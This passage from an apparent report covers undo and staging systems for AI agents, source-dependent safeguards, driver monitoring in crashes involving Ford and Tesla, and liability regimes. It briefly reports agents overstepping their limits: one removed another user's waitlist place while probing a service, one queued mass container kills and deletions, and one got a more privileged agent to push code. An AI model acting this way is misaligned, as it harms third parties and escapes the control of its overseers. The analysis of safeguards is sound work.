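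Restoring a snapshot of the whole disk has the opposite problem, because it can also undo changes that should be kept. Suppose an agent mistakenly rewrites the second paragraph of a shared document at 10:00 and a colleague corrects the fifth at 10:20. Restoring the 9:59 snapshot removes both edits. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in both of their tests with later edits. In *EvoUndo* (2026), restoring a full snapshot lost later valid changes in all 300 trials.

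A three-way merge can avoid this by comparing the original, the agent's version and the current version, then reversing only what the agent changed. This worked in Waghmare and Sufi's tests when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the software left the conflict for someone to resolve. Software may be able to prevent a loss without knowing who acted, but to undo one party's edits and keep another's, it needs at least a record of which session made each edit.

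### Undo built around the agent

Researchers have built systems that record an agent's changes as it works, but these are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory over time, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots, so the agent can see what a command did and undo it. This covers changes made by shell commands as well as the editing tool, because both go through the file system. Agents detected and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them in the staging area. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS.

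Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, borrowed the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. Their system works in three steps:

1. The agent's file changes go to a shadow copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Outgoing messages wait in an outbox.
2. When the task is finished, the software checks the changes and messages together.
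3. If they pass, it applies the changes and releases the messages. If not, it discards both.

The researchers tested Cordon's undo on five scripted mistakes, in 15 trials. Cordon discarded the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent's task could resume correctly in all 15. Two common Git commands for undoing changes left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task couldn't resume in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of 15 but didn't restore file permissions. The test was small, but it shows that what "undo" restores can differ considerably between tools.

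Cordon's safety checks also slow tasks down. In a separate set of 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 26 seconds without Cordon to 31 seconds with it when a person approved every risky action.

Like a check in the agent's program, Cordon doesn't cover commands the user types elsewhere. It also can't undo the effects of a tool it can't observe. Soft delete at the host covers deletions from every source that uses the host.

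### Messages, payments and leaks

Backups can't reverse an injury, and even for data, undo works best when nobody else has seen it. A company can delete an email from its own server, but the recipient may already have read it. Restoring a file doesn't take back a copy that an attacker has downloaded. The owner of a leaked password can change it so that the copy becomes useless, but a patient can't change a leaked medical history.

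An agent's actions can affect people who have no connection to it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while testing what a booking service allowed. When the user asked it to undo the removal, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The booking service could have preserved the place with a soft delete, but the user's own backups could not have restored it.

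Designers can delay actions like these or add a compensating action, which offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the software can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee. It can't unsend the email, so Atomix holds it until all the bookings succeed.

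The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, because a step had failed or the plan had changed. Compensation alone let 400 go out, since it acts only after an email is sent. Atomix let none go out, and it still delivered all 500 valid emails in a parallel test. But when the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails, 300 went out. An engineer therefore still has to predict which actions can't be undone.

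Holding an action also has limits. An agent can't get a reply to an email that hasn't been sent, and an urgent warning may be useless an hour later. If a task ends with payments to two banks, holding them can't guarantee that both succeed, because the first may go through and the second fail.

Services could make such limits clearer. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each API call return instructions for undoing it and any deadline for doing so. It notes that some services might reverse an action but not the payment for it. With this information, an agent's software, or a shop's website when a person clicks "buy", could treat a cancellable order differently from a final one.

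### When people want the data gone

Keeping deleted data can confuse the person who deleted it. A Railway customer who posted as meirelon saw the message "deleted" but found the volume still listed, took this for a fault and kept repeating the deletion. Railway was keeping the volume for 48 hours before erasing it. The customer suggested a message saying that Railway had queued the deletion and would keep the data for that time, which would have prevented the confusion with almost no work.

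The delay can do more harm when the data is about someone else. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay". A 48-hour window delays erasure only a little, but a monthly backup kept for 89 days delays it much longer. Soft delete helps by hiding the data at once, but anyone with restore access can bring it back. Someone who deletes private photos from an account shared with an abusive partner may need them destroyed immediately.

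A service can offer immediate destruction as a separate command that the owner has to confirm on a phone. It can also keep a list of erased records' identifiers and delete those records again whenever it restores an older backup. The list has to survive an accident that destroys the database, so it belongs with the backups stored separately.

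## When a safeguard should take account of who is acting

Delaying every deletion makes sense when a delay costs a tenth of a cent. If each delay takes up a reviewer's time, it may be better to delay only the riskier deletions. Who issued a command can be a good indicator of its risk.

People and AI agents make mistakes at different rates and work at different speeds. Anthropic describes a session in which its own agent tried to kill processes in about 2,000 running containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands in time. A person could have typed the same commands, but an agent can issue many in the time a person takes to reconsider one.

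The best fallback can also depend on the person. A car whose software can't handle the road ahead can hand control to a driver who is watching, but if the driver is asleep it has to slow down and stop by itself.

### What knowing the source is worth

Suppose people issue half of a company's deletions and AI agents issue the other half. One in 2,000 deletions issued by people is harmful, compared with one in 100 issued by agents. A harmful deletion costs $1,000. Holding a deletion for review costs $1 and always prevents the harm.

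Letting a person's deletion through costs an average of 1,000/2,000, or $0.50, which is less than the cost of holding it. Letting an agent's deletion through costs an average of $10. The cheapest policy is therefore to hold only the agents' deletions, at an average cost per deletion of

0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.75

Holding everything costs $1 per deletion and holding nothing costs $5.25, so knowing the source saves 25 cents per deletion.

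That saving assumes the company's labels are always right. Suppose instead that each label is wrong with probability q. An agent's deletion with a "person" label goes through and costs $10 instead of $1. A person's deletion with an "agent" label waits for review and costs $1 instead of $0.50. The average cost in dollars becomes

0.75 + 0.5 × 9q + 0.5 × 0.5q = 0.75 + 4.75q

This reaches $1 when q is 0.25/4.75, or about 5%. If more than about 5% of labels are wrong, the company should ignore the labels and hold everything.

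Mistaking an agent for a person costs 18 times as much as the opposite mistake. The company can avoid the more expensive mistake by treating every doubtful deletion as an agent's. If the only mislabeled deletions are people's, the policy costs at most $1, because at worst it holds every deletion.

The value of the label also depends on the cost of holding a deletion:

| Cost of holding one deletion | Hold none | Hold all | Hold only agents' | Saving from a perfect label |
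|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $5.25 | $0.10 | $0.30 | None |
| $1 | $5.25 | $1.00 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| $5 | $5.25 | $5.00 | $2.75 | $2.25 |
| $12 | $5.25 | $12.00 | $6.25 | None |

If holding a deletion costs 10 cents, the company should hold every one, since even a person's deletion does 50 cents of harm on average. It should hold none if the cost is $12. The label is useful only when holding costs between $0.50 and $10, the average harm from a person's deletion and from an AI's. Under the intervention rule p × e × L > c, knowing the source helps only if it changes whether some commands meet the rule and the labels are accurate enough that mistakes don't cancel out the saving.

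Engineers can sometimes avoid having to label an actor as human or AI by making the safeguard less burdensome. If they rely on the label, they have to keep the error rates up to date, because AI systems change quickly. For example, during a project with the AI safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the share of test attacks that its classifier missed from 12% to 7%.

### Driver monitoring

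Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column monitors the driver's eyes and head while the software is steering, so this safeguard depends on who is acting. The car can easily detect that BlueCruise is on, but it has to infer whether the driver is supervising.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how BlueCruise monitors drivers' attention. The car alerts drivers who look away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. In a mode that requires hands on the wheel, it measures the turning force on the wheel and displays a warning after 15 seconds without any.

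On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver had repeatedly looked away, probably at the navigation screen, with only brief glances at the road. Each glance could restart the five-second timer that triggers an alert, and at that speed a car covers 167 m in five seconds. If half a second is enough to restart the timer, a driver who repeatedly looks at the screen for 4.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second can look away for 90% of the trip without an alert.

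Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. The camera couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and Ford had not designed it to detect drunkenness.

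Sensors on the steering wheel are also easy to satisfy, because a nudge shows that someone is there but not that they have looked up. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that they drove over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

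In all three examples, the car could treat an inattentive driver as an attentive one. That error is usually more dangerous than the reverse, as is labelling an AI agent's deletion as a person's.

In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered in the moments before impact. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car. The NTSB also judged that the cars' automatic emergency braking probably couldn't have handled either situation. An attentive driver was therefore the main protection left. The crashes show why driver monitoring is worth having despite its mistakes, since it covers some situations that the source-independent safeguard can't yet handle.

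The NTSB recommended improvements to both kinds of safeguard. It asked Ford to detect short distractions that add up over a longer period and to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, because drivers could use BlueCruise with the braking switched off. And it asked for tighter control of speed, because even cruise control that follows speed limits let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. Emergency braking and speed control don't depend on detecting whether the driver is paying attention. At 45 mph, the Philadelphia car would have had less than 40% of the kinetic energy it had at 72 mph, and its collision warning would have been more likely to sound sooner.

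### A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see prices. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, responded by telling staff in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

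Amazon denied this to Fortune and said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that none of the outages involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reporting makes the denial harder to assess. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times viewed two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. Only the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported on a note in which Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. Amazon points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. The sign-off rule may have been a plan that Amazon dropped or a misreading of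 the email, but there is no public evidence that it ever took effect.

A rule like this would still be a useful test of source-dependent safeguards, because a company has to know which changes are AI-assisted to apply it. The company could ask engineers to declare them, or have the coding tool mark them automatically. In the wiki incident, the AI gave bad advice but a person acted on it, so an automatic mark on AI-written code would have missed the problem. A declaration would have caught it only if the engineer had thought to mention the advice, and engineers in a hurry have a reason to leave it out if declaring it means waiting for another approval. The rule would also sometimes waste a senior engineer's time, for example on a spelling correction made with an AI tool.

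As AI writes more of the code, the label also becomes less useful. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. If agents issued 80% of the deletions in the earlier example, a perfect label would save 10 cents per deletion instead of 25. The company should then ignore the labels if more than about 1.4% were wrong.

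Companies can instead base the level of review on what a change could damage. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 Amazon systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. Engineers reportedly need additional approvals, more documentation and automated checks before making critical changes to these systems. One of the March outages reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders, so a delay of a few hours could easily be worthwhile. The rules depend on the system, not on who wrote the change, so they would also cover an engineer who had followed bad advice from an AI, a colleague or a wiki.

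Anthropic also sorts its code by risk, according to Clinton. Some codebases always require human approval. In others, AI reviewers can approve changes, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

The choice of reviewer can matter as much as who wrote the change. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 with the classifier alone to 943. A senior engineer who reviews a few important changes may do much better than a tester clicking through prompts, but the result suggests that requiring a human to approve every AI-assisted change could add very little.

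### Whether people relax when a safeguard stands behind them

A safeguard can change how often people make mistakes. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) recorded 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks as if it were their own. The car had Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The researchers noted when drivers used their eyes and hands for something else, such as handling a phone or eating, and when they had both hands off the wheel.

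In the last two weeks, both kinds of behaviour were more likely with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. The study divided the drivers into three groups by the version of the car's software. In the first two groups, both behaviours became more likely with Pilot Assist after the first two weeks, which suggests that drivers relaxed as they got used to the system. Throughout the study, drivers in the third group were distracted for more than 30% of the time they were using Pilot Assist, according to IIHS.

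The study is stronger evidence that drivers pay less attention with Pilot Assist than it is for the size of the effect. Drivers chose when to turn the system on, and they may have done so on easy stretches where they would have been less attentive anyway. The third group's training had also emphasised the system's benefits. Each group had only nine or ten people, so one or two heavy phone users could have changed its average a lot. The third group held a phone for 9.0% of the time on highways, whether or not the system was on, compared with 1.9% and 0.8% in the other two groups.

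A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence that sharing control can slow people down. *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025) studied response inhibition, the ability to stop an action once it has become inappropriate. In a task that imitated some aspects of partly automated driving, people shared control with an AI that often but not always stopped the action for them. People stopped significantly more slowly under this arrangement, even when the AI didn't intervene. A quick human response matters most when the AI fails, though a laboratory task can't show how much longer a driver would take to brake.

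A person and a machine together can still be safer than the person alone, even if the person reacts more slowly because the machine is there. Suppose a person alone fails to stop in 5% of emergencies, and we add a machine that stops in 90% of them. If the person failed in 20% of the emergencies that the machine missed, both would fail in only 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of all emergencies. The person would have to fail in half of those the machine missed before the two together were no better than the person alone. If the machine stopped in only 50% of emergencies, that threshold would fall to 10%. Relaxing is therefore a more serious problem when the safeguard is weak, particularly if people think it is strong.

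The driving studies also concern assistance that is active all the time, so drivers soon learn to expect it. But automatic emergency braking may not intervene for months. PARTS counted actual crashes, so the 49% reduction in rear-end crashes it found already reflects any extra carelessness the braking causes. That carelessness therefore hasn't cancelled out the benefit.

The evidence on relaxation supports monitoring drivers more closely when software does most of the driving, but not turning off a safeguard to keep people alert, unless their alertness would prevent more harm than the safeguard does.

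### Designing systems so that responsibility can be traced

Some researchers argue that engineers should decide in advance who will be responsible for an AI system's actions and build it so that others can trace that responsibility. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, build on a theory by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions:

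1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant people's moral reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature.
2. Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and what effects it may have.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn these conditions into four design properties. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Another is that the AI's actions should be clearly linked to people who know they are responsible for them.

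Ford made drivers responsible for hazards that BlueCruise missed, but the owner's manual didn't specifically tell them that the cruise control doesn't respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. A driver who doesn't know this may watch for the wrong dangers. Applying the principle before the Ford crashes would have meant telling drivers about the limit or changing the design. Either could protect people, so traceable responsibility can help prevent harm as well as assign blame.

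Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify systems by how much a person can affect the result. They borrow a model from the theory of computation in which a program can consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers. In their version, the oracle is a human:

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Example: planning a car journey |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Only stop the program | Accept or reject the one route it suggests |
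| Endpoint action | Make one decision that ends the process | Choose among several routes |
| Involved interaction | Exchange information with it any number of times | Discuss the purpose of the trip and perhaps take the train instead |

Mathematically, an endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the program queries the oracle once and outputs the oracle's answer. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program can query it repeatedly and use each answer in its next step.

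Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person can follow the program's steps and correct them along the way. But it also makes legal responsibility for the result harder to assign. They consider this trade-off unavoidable and warn courts against making the human the default scapegoat. They classify Uber's test car in Tempe as trivial monitoring, since the operator could take over but could not otherwise influence the software's decisions. The law still held the operator responsible, not the company.

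Automatic steering involves a similar trade-off. If a system switches off whenever the driver turns the wheel, it is always clear who is steering. But according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to such systems are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems allow some shared steering. A design that makes responsibility easier to trace may therefore make a crash more likely.

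Critics of putting responsibility first can reply that protection should come first and inquiry later. The Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, another of Chiodo and colleagues' examples, shows how dangerous it can be to require an answer before acting. The cathedral's alarm sent a message to an employee, and a guard had to confirm the fire before anyone called the fire brigade. The guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and no one called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. The guard was checking whether there was a fire, not who had started it, but a safeguard that waits to find out who acted would cause the same kind of delay.

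The two positions are usually compatible. Engineers can assign responsibilities before a system goes into use, let its safeguards act without identifying anyone, and keep records for an inquiry. The positions conflict only when clearer responsibility requires a less safe design. Engineers should then usually choose the safer design, since an inquiry can correct a mistaken judgment about blame but can't undo a death. The inquiry still has to happen, because drivers and manufacturers may take less care if they never face consequences for carelessness. No-fault insurance raises the same concern.

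### Records in cars and separate identities for agents

An inquiry can wait until later only if someone has kept the facts. The NTSB found that the United States had no federal requirement for cars to record data about partial automation. After the San Antonio crash, investigators had information about the driver's gaze in the last five seconds, but one of the data sets about driving modes and alerts ended about five and a half minutes before the impact. By design, the car did not record whether the version of cruise control that follows speed limits was on, or what speed limit the car had detected.

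The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to record which systems were available and engaged, when a system wouldn't turn on, what alerts the driver received and what faults occurred. These records should cover emergency braking and driver monitoring as well as the automation. The car should also notify its manufacturer of serious crashes, because Ford's data programs didn't transmit direct signs of a crash such as an airbag opening.

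Better records would not settle every dispute about fault, since formal measures of responsibility also depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. But they could settle narrower questions, such as why Autopilot aborted in the Card Sound Road crash. The existing records show only that it did, and a mandatory field for the reason would have removed one source of argument.

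The equivalent step for software is to give each agent its own identity. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had treated AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. Clinton recommends giving each agent an identity for a single purpose, with only the permissions it needs. Anthropic logs every automated approval, every use of a tool and every message between agents, so its staff can later trace who or what made each decision. Separate identities also help prevent harm, because a company can block a misbehaving agent without locking out the programmer who started it.

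One agent can act through another. Anthropic had an agent that investigated software failures and could only write new documents, post in company channels and read logs from live systems. After a model upgrade, it asked a second agent, which could write code, to release a fix. A human review stopped the change. If it had gone through, a record of only who made the change would have included the second agent but not the one that started it. A useful record therefore also has to include who asked for each action and who approved it.

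Labels that are too unreliable for a live safeguard can still reveal patterns in the records. Suppose 10% of the labels in the deletion example are wrong, twice the level at which the company should stop using them to decide which deletions to hold. Then 0.905% of deletions labeled "agent" would be harmful, and 0.145% of those labeled "person". That ratio is about 6 to 1 rather than the true 20 to 1, but it is enough for engineers to see that the agents need attention. It isn't enough to justify disciplining an employee over a single harmful deletion, because agents would have issued about 69% of the harmful deletions labeled "person".

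## Compensating victims before fault is settled

An inquiry into a crash can take years and still be useful to the engineers who design the next car, but an injured person has to pay for surgery, care and rent in the meantime. If the law delays compensation until someone has decided how to divide the blame, the victim has to cover those expenses while waiting and may get little or nothing if the decision goes against them.

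### How the percentages set the sum in Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami reached its verdict on the Card Sound Road crash in August 2025, more than six years after George McGee's Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, the jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, a total of $129 million. It held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

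Florida's law on shared fault, section 768.81 in the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), makes each liable party pay only its own percentage. Tesla's part was therefore

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million

of which $19.5 million went to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The other $86.4 million was McGee's share. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, so they keep whatever he paid and can't collect the rest from Tesla. Each percentage point that the jury moved between the driver and the company was worth $1.29 million to the victims.

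The plaintiffs didn't have to prove that Tesla had been careless. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes in a brief supporting the company, they tried the case only on strict liability, under which a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm. But Florida's statute also requires the court to divide responsibility in strict liability claims, so calculating the payment still required deciding how much of the harm to attribute to each party.

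The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. They require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Florida limits them in most cases to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that the limit applies to the $42.6 million left after the division of fault, which would cut the punitive award to about $128 million. On this reading, a smaller share of fault for Tesla reduces both the compensatory damages it owes and the limit on punitive damages. The full $200 million would stand only if the jury had assigned Tesla at least about 52% of the responsibility.

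In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the whole verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief of 9 July 2026 in which those states' attorneys general asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated the same day, lists the appeal as pending.

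### What the two sides argue

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. The company also says that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that large verdicts will lead manufacturers to withdraw features that save lives.

The plaintiffs named three things the car lacked: a block on using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The first two were their stronger arguments. The owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee turn it on along Card Sound Road. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three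 months. He often got it back by stopping, shifting into Park and then into Drive. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout. He testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, counters that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false braking, and so more rear-end collisions. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't apply to blocking use on unsuitable roads or to a longer lockout, because neither affects braking.

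Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Drivers of ordinary cars had also run that stop sign. The jury's 33% figure is a judgment about what a distracted man would have done in a different car, and experiments on blame suggest that such judgments depend partly on how the events are described.

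Tesla also held most of the evidence. It had told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data didn't exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that the judge penalised the company in October 2025 for deliberate violations. Tesla points out in its motion that the court had earlier found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. Either way, the victims needed a forensic specialist to get the data.

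Most such cases never reach a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that Tesla has usually settled shortly before trial. A settlement compensates victims without deciding who was at fault, but the amount still depends on what each side expects a jury to decide. The Model S settlement also took three and a half years. In the Florida case, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

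It also mattered that the victims, Benavides and Angulo, bore no fault that could reduce their damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would have collected nothing. Florida now also bars anyone more than half responsible for their own harm from collecting.

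The Chamber of Commerce mainly objects that the verdict turns manufacturers into insurers of everyone their customers hurt. Several legal systems avoid this objection by having an insurer or the state pay victims first.

### Joint and several liability

Under joint and several liability, anyone who is legally responsible for part of an indivisible harm owes the victim all of it. It works in three steps:

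1. The victim proves that at least one party is liable, for example that the car was defective and the defect contributed to the injury.
2. The victim collects the full sum from that party, or from any combination of liable parties, but only once.
3. The party that paid claims "contribution" from the others according to their shares.

The court still has to divide the fault, but the victim doesn't have to wait for it to do so, or bear the loss if one party can't pay. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in the Florida case, less a credit for McGee's settlement.

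Florida used to have joint and several liability. RumbergerKirk's *Potential Exposure Under Florida’s Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape* describes how the legislature cut it back in 1987 and again in 1999, and a 2006 law ended it for most claims. The 1987 version kept it for economic losses, such as medical bills, if the defendant's fault at least equalled the victim's. Even that version would probably not have helped in the Tesla case, because Tesla describes the compensatory award as purely non-economic.

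The argument for Florida's present rule is that a company with 1% of the fault shouldn't have to pay all the damages just because the other party at fault can't pay. The objection is that when a driver can't pay their share, the pedestrian bears that loss despite having no fault.

### The UK's insurer-pays-first rule

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 applies in Great Britain to cars that can lawfully drive themselves. Section 2 makes the insurer liable if an insured car, while driving itself, causes an accident that injures someone or damages property. The victim must prove that the car was driving itself, that it caused the accident and what the losses were, but nobody has to prove a defect or carelessness.

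Section 5 then lets the insurer recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. The insurer must prove whatever the victim would have had to, including a defect if it relies on product liability. The two companies still dispute who caused the accident, but by then the victim has been paid.

The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because that person negligently let the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate. The policy can also exclude cover for the injuries of an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, but the insurer still pays an injured pedestrian.

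The act doesn't cover driver assistance. Under section 8, a car is "driving itself" only if no one is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Autopilot and BlueCruise require monitoring, so the act would not cover the crashes in Key Largo, San Antonio and Philadelphia. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 introduces a system for authorising self-driving vehicles, which the government planned to have fully in place in the second half of 2027, but it doesn't extend the earlier act to driver assistance.

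A pedestrian hit in Britain by a car with driver assistance relies on ordinary motor insurance. If the driver was careless, the driver's insurer must pay the whole judgment, because the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to have insurance with no upper limit for injuries. The insurer can then seek a contribution from the manufacturer. A victim of a driver like McGee would probably get full compensation without mentioning the software.

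The British scheme doesn't cover shared control, where attribution is hardest. Suppose software makes a Level 2 car swerve into a pedestrian so suddenly that an attentive driver can't correct it. The car wasn't "driving itself", so the 2018 act doesn't apply, and the driver wasn't careless, so the pedestrian has no ordinary claim against the insurer. The pedestrian has to bring a claim against the manufacturer and prove a defect.

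### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

A victim must prove three things: that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, and the directive makes the other points easier to prove in several ways:

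- If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If proof is excessively difficult because the product is technically complex, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

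The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving, for example, that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may limit that defence.

Article 13 covers shared control: a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. If a defect in an assistance system and a driver's inattention together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian full compensation and has to pursue the driver for a share under national law. The 1985 directive had an equivalent rule, but the new one clearly includes software and helps claimants with proof. A rule that counts withheld crash data against the manufacturer would have helped the plaintiffs in Florida.

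Under the directive, national courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. The directive covers only injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A family whose agent deletes its photos might therefore have a claim, but PocketOS wouldn't, because its database was for business. Someone whose agent only spent too much money wouldn't have a claim either.

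### New Zealand's accident compensation

New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault since 1974. Under the Accident Compensation Act 2001, an injured person files a claim, usually through a doctor, with the Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body. The claimant has to show only that an accident caused a physical injury, though cover for mental harm is more limited. The person is covered whether a driver, a program or nobody was at fault.

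The corporation pays for treatment and rehabilitation. It also pays 80% of lost earnings after the first week, up to a maximum, and a limited lump sum for permanent impairment. The money comes from levies on earnings, employers, fuel and vehicle licences, and from general taxation.

In exchange, section 317 of the act bars lawsuits for compensation over injuries the scheme covers. Victims can still sue for exemplary damages, New Zealand's equivalent of punitive damages, but courts award these only for conduct far worse than ordinary carelessness. Benavides's parents would have received help with funeral costs, but they would have received a survivor's grant and weekly payments only if they had depended on her income. These payments would have been far smaller than the $59 million the Florida jury awarded for their grief.

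### One pedestrian under all four rules

Suppose a car with driver assistance hits a pedestrian, causing $200,000 in treatment costs, $300,000 in lost earnings, and pain and suffering that a court would value at $500,000, totaling $1 million. The driver was careless and bears 67% of the fault, and a defect accounts for the other 33%. In the United States, the driver has only $100,000 in insurance and savings. That is realistic for Florida, which didn't generally require drivers to insure against injuring other people at the time of McGee's crash.

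The table shows what the pedestrian gets if a court accepts that there was a defect, and what they get if they can't prove one. For comparison, it includes Florida's rule and a British case in which the car was driving itself.

| Rule | With a proven defect | Without one | What the pedestrian must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's separate shares | $430,000 | $100,000 | The fault of the driver, and a defect for the manufacturer's share |
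| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | A defect, to get more than the driver has |
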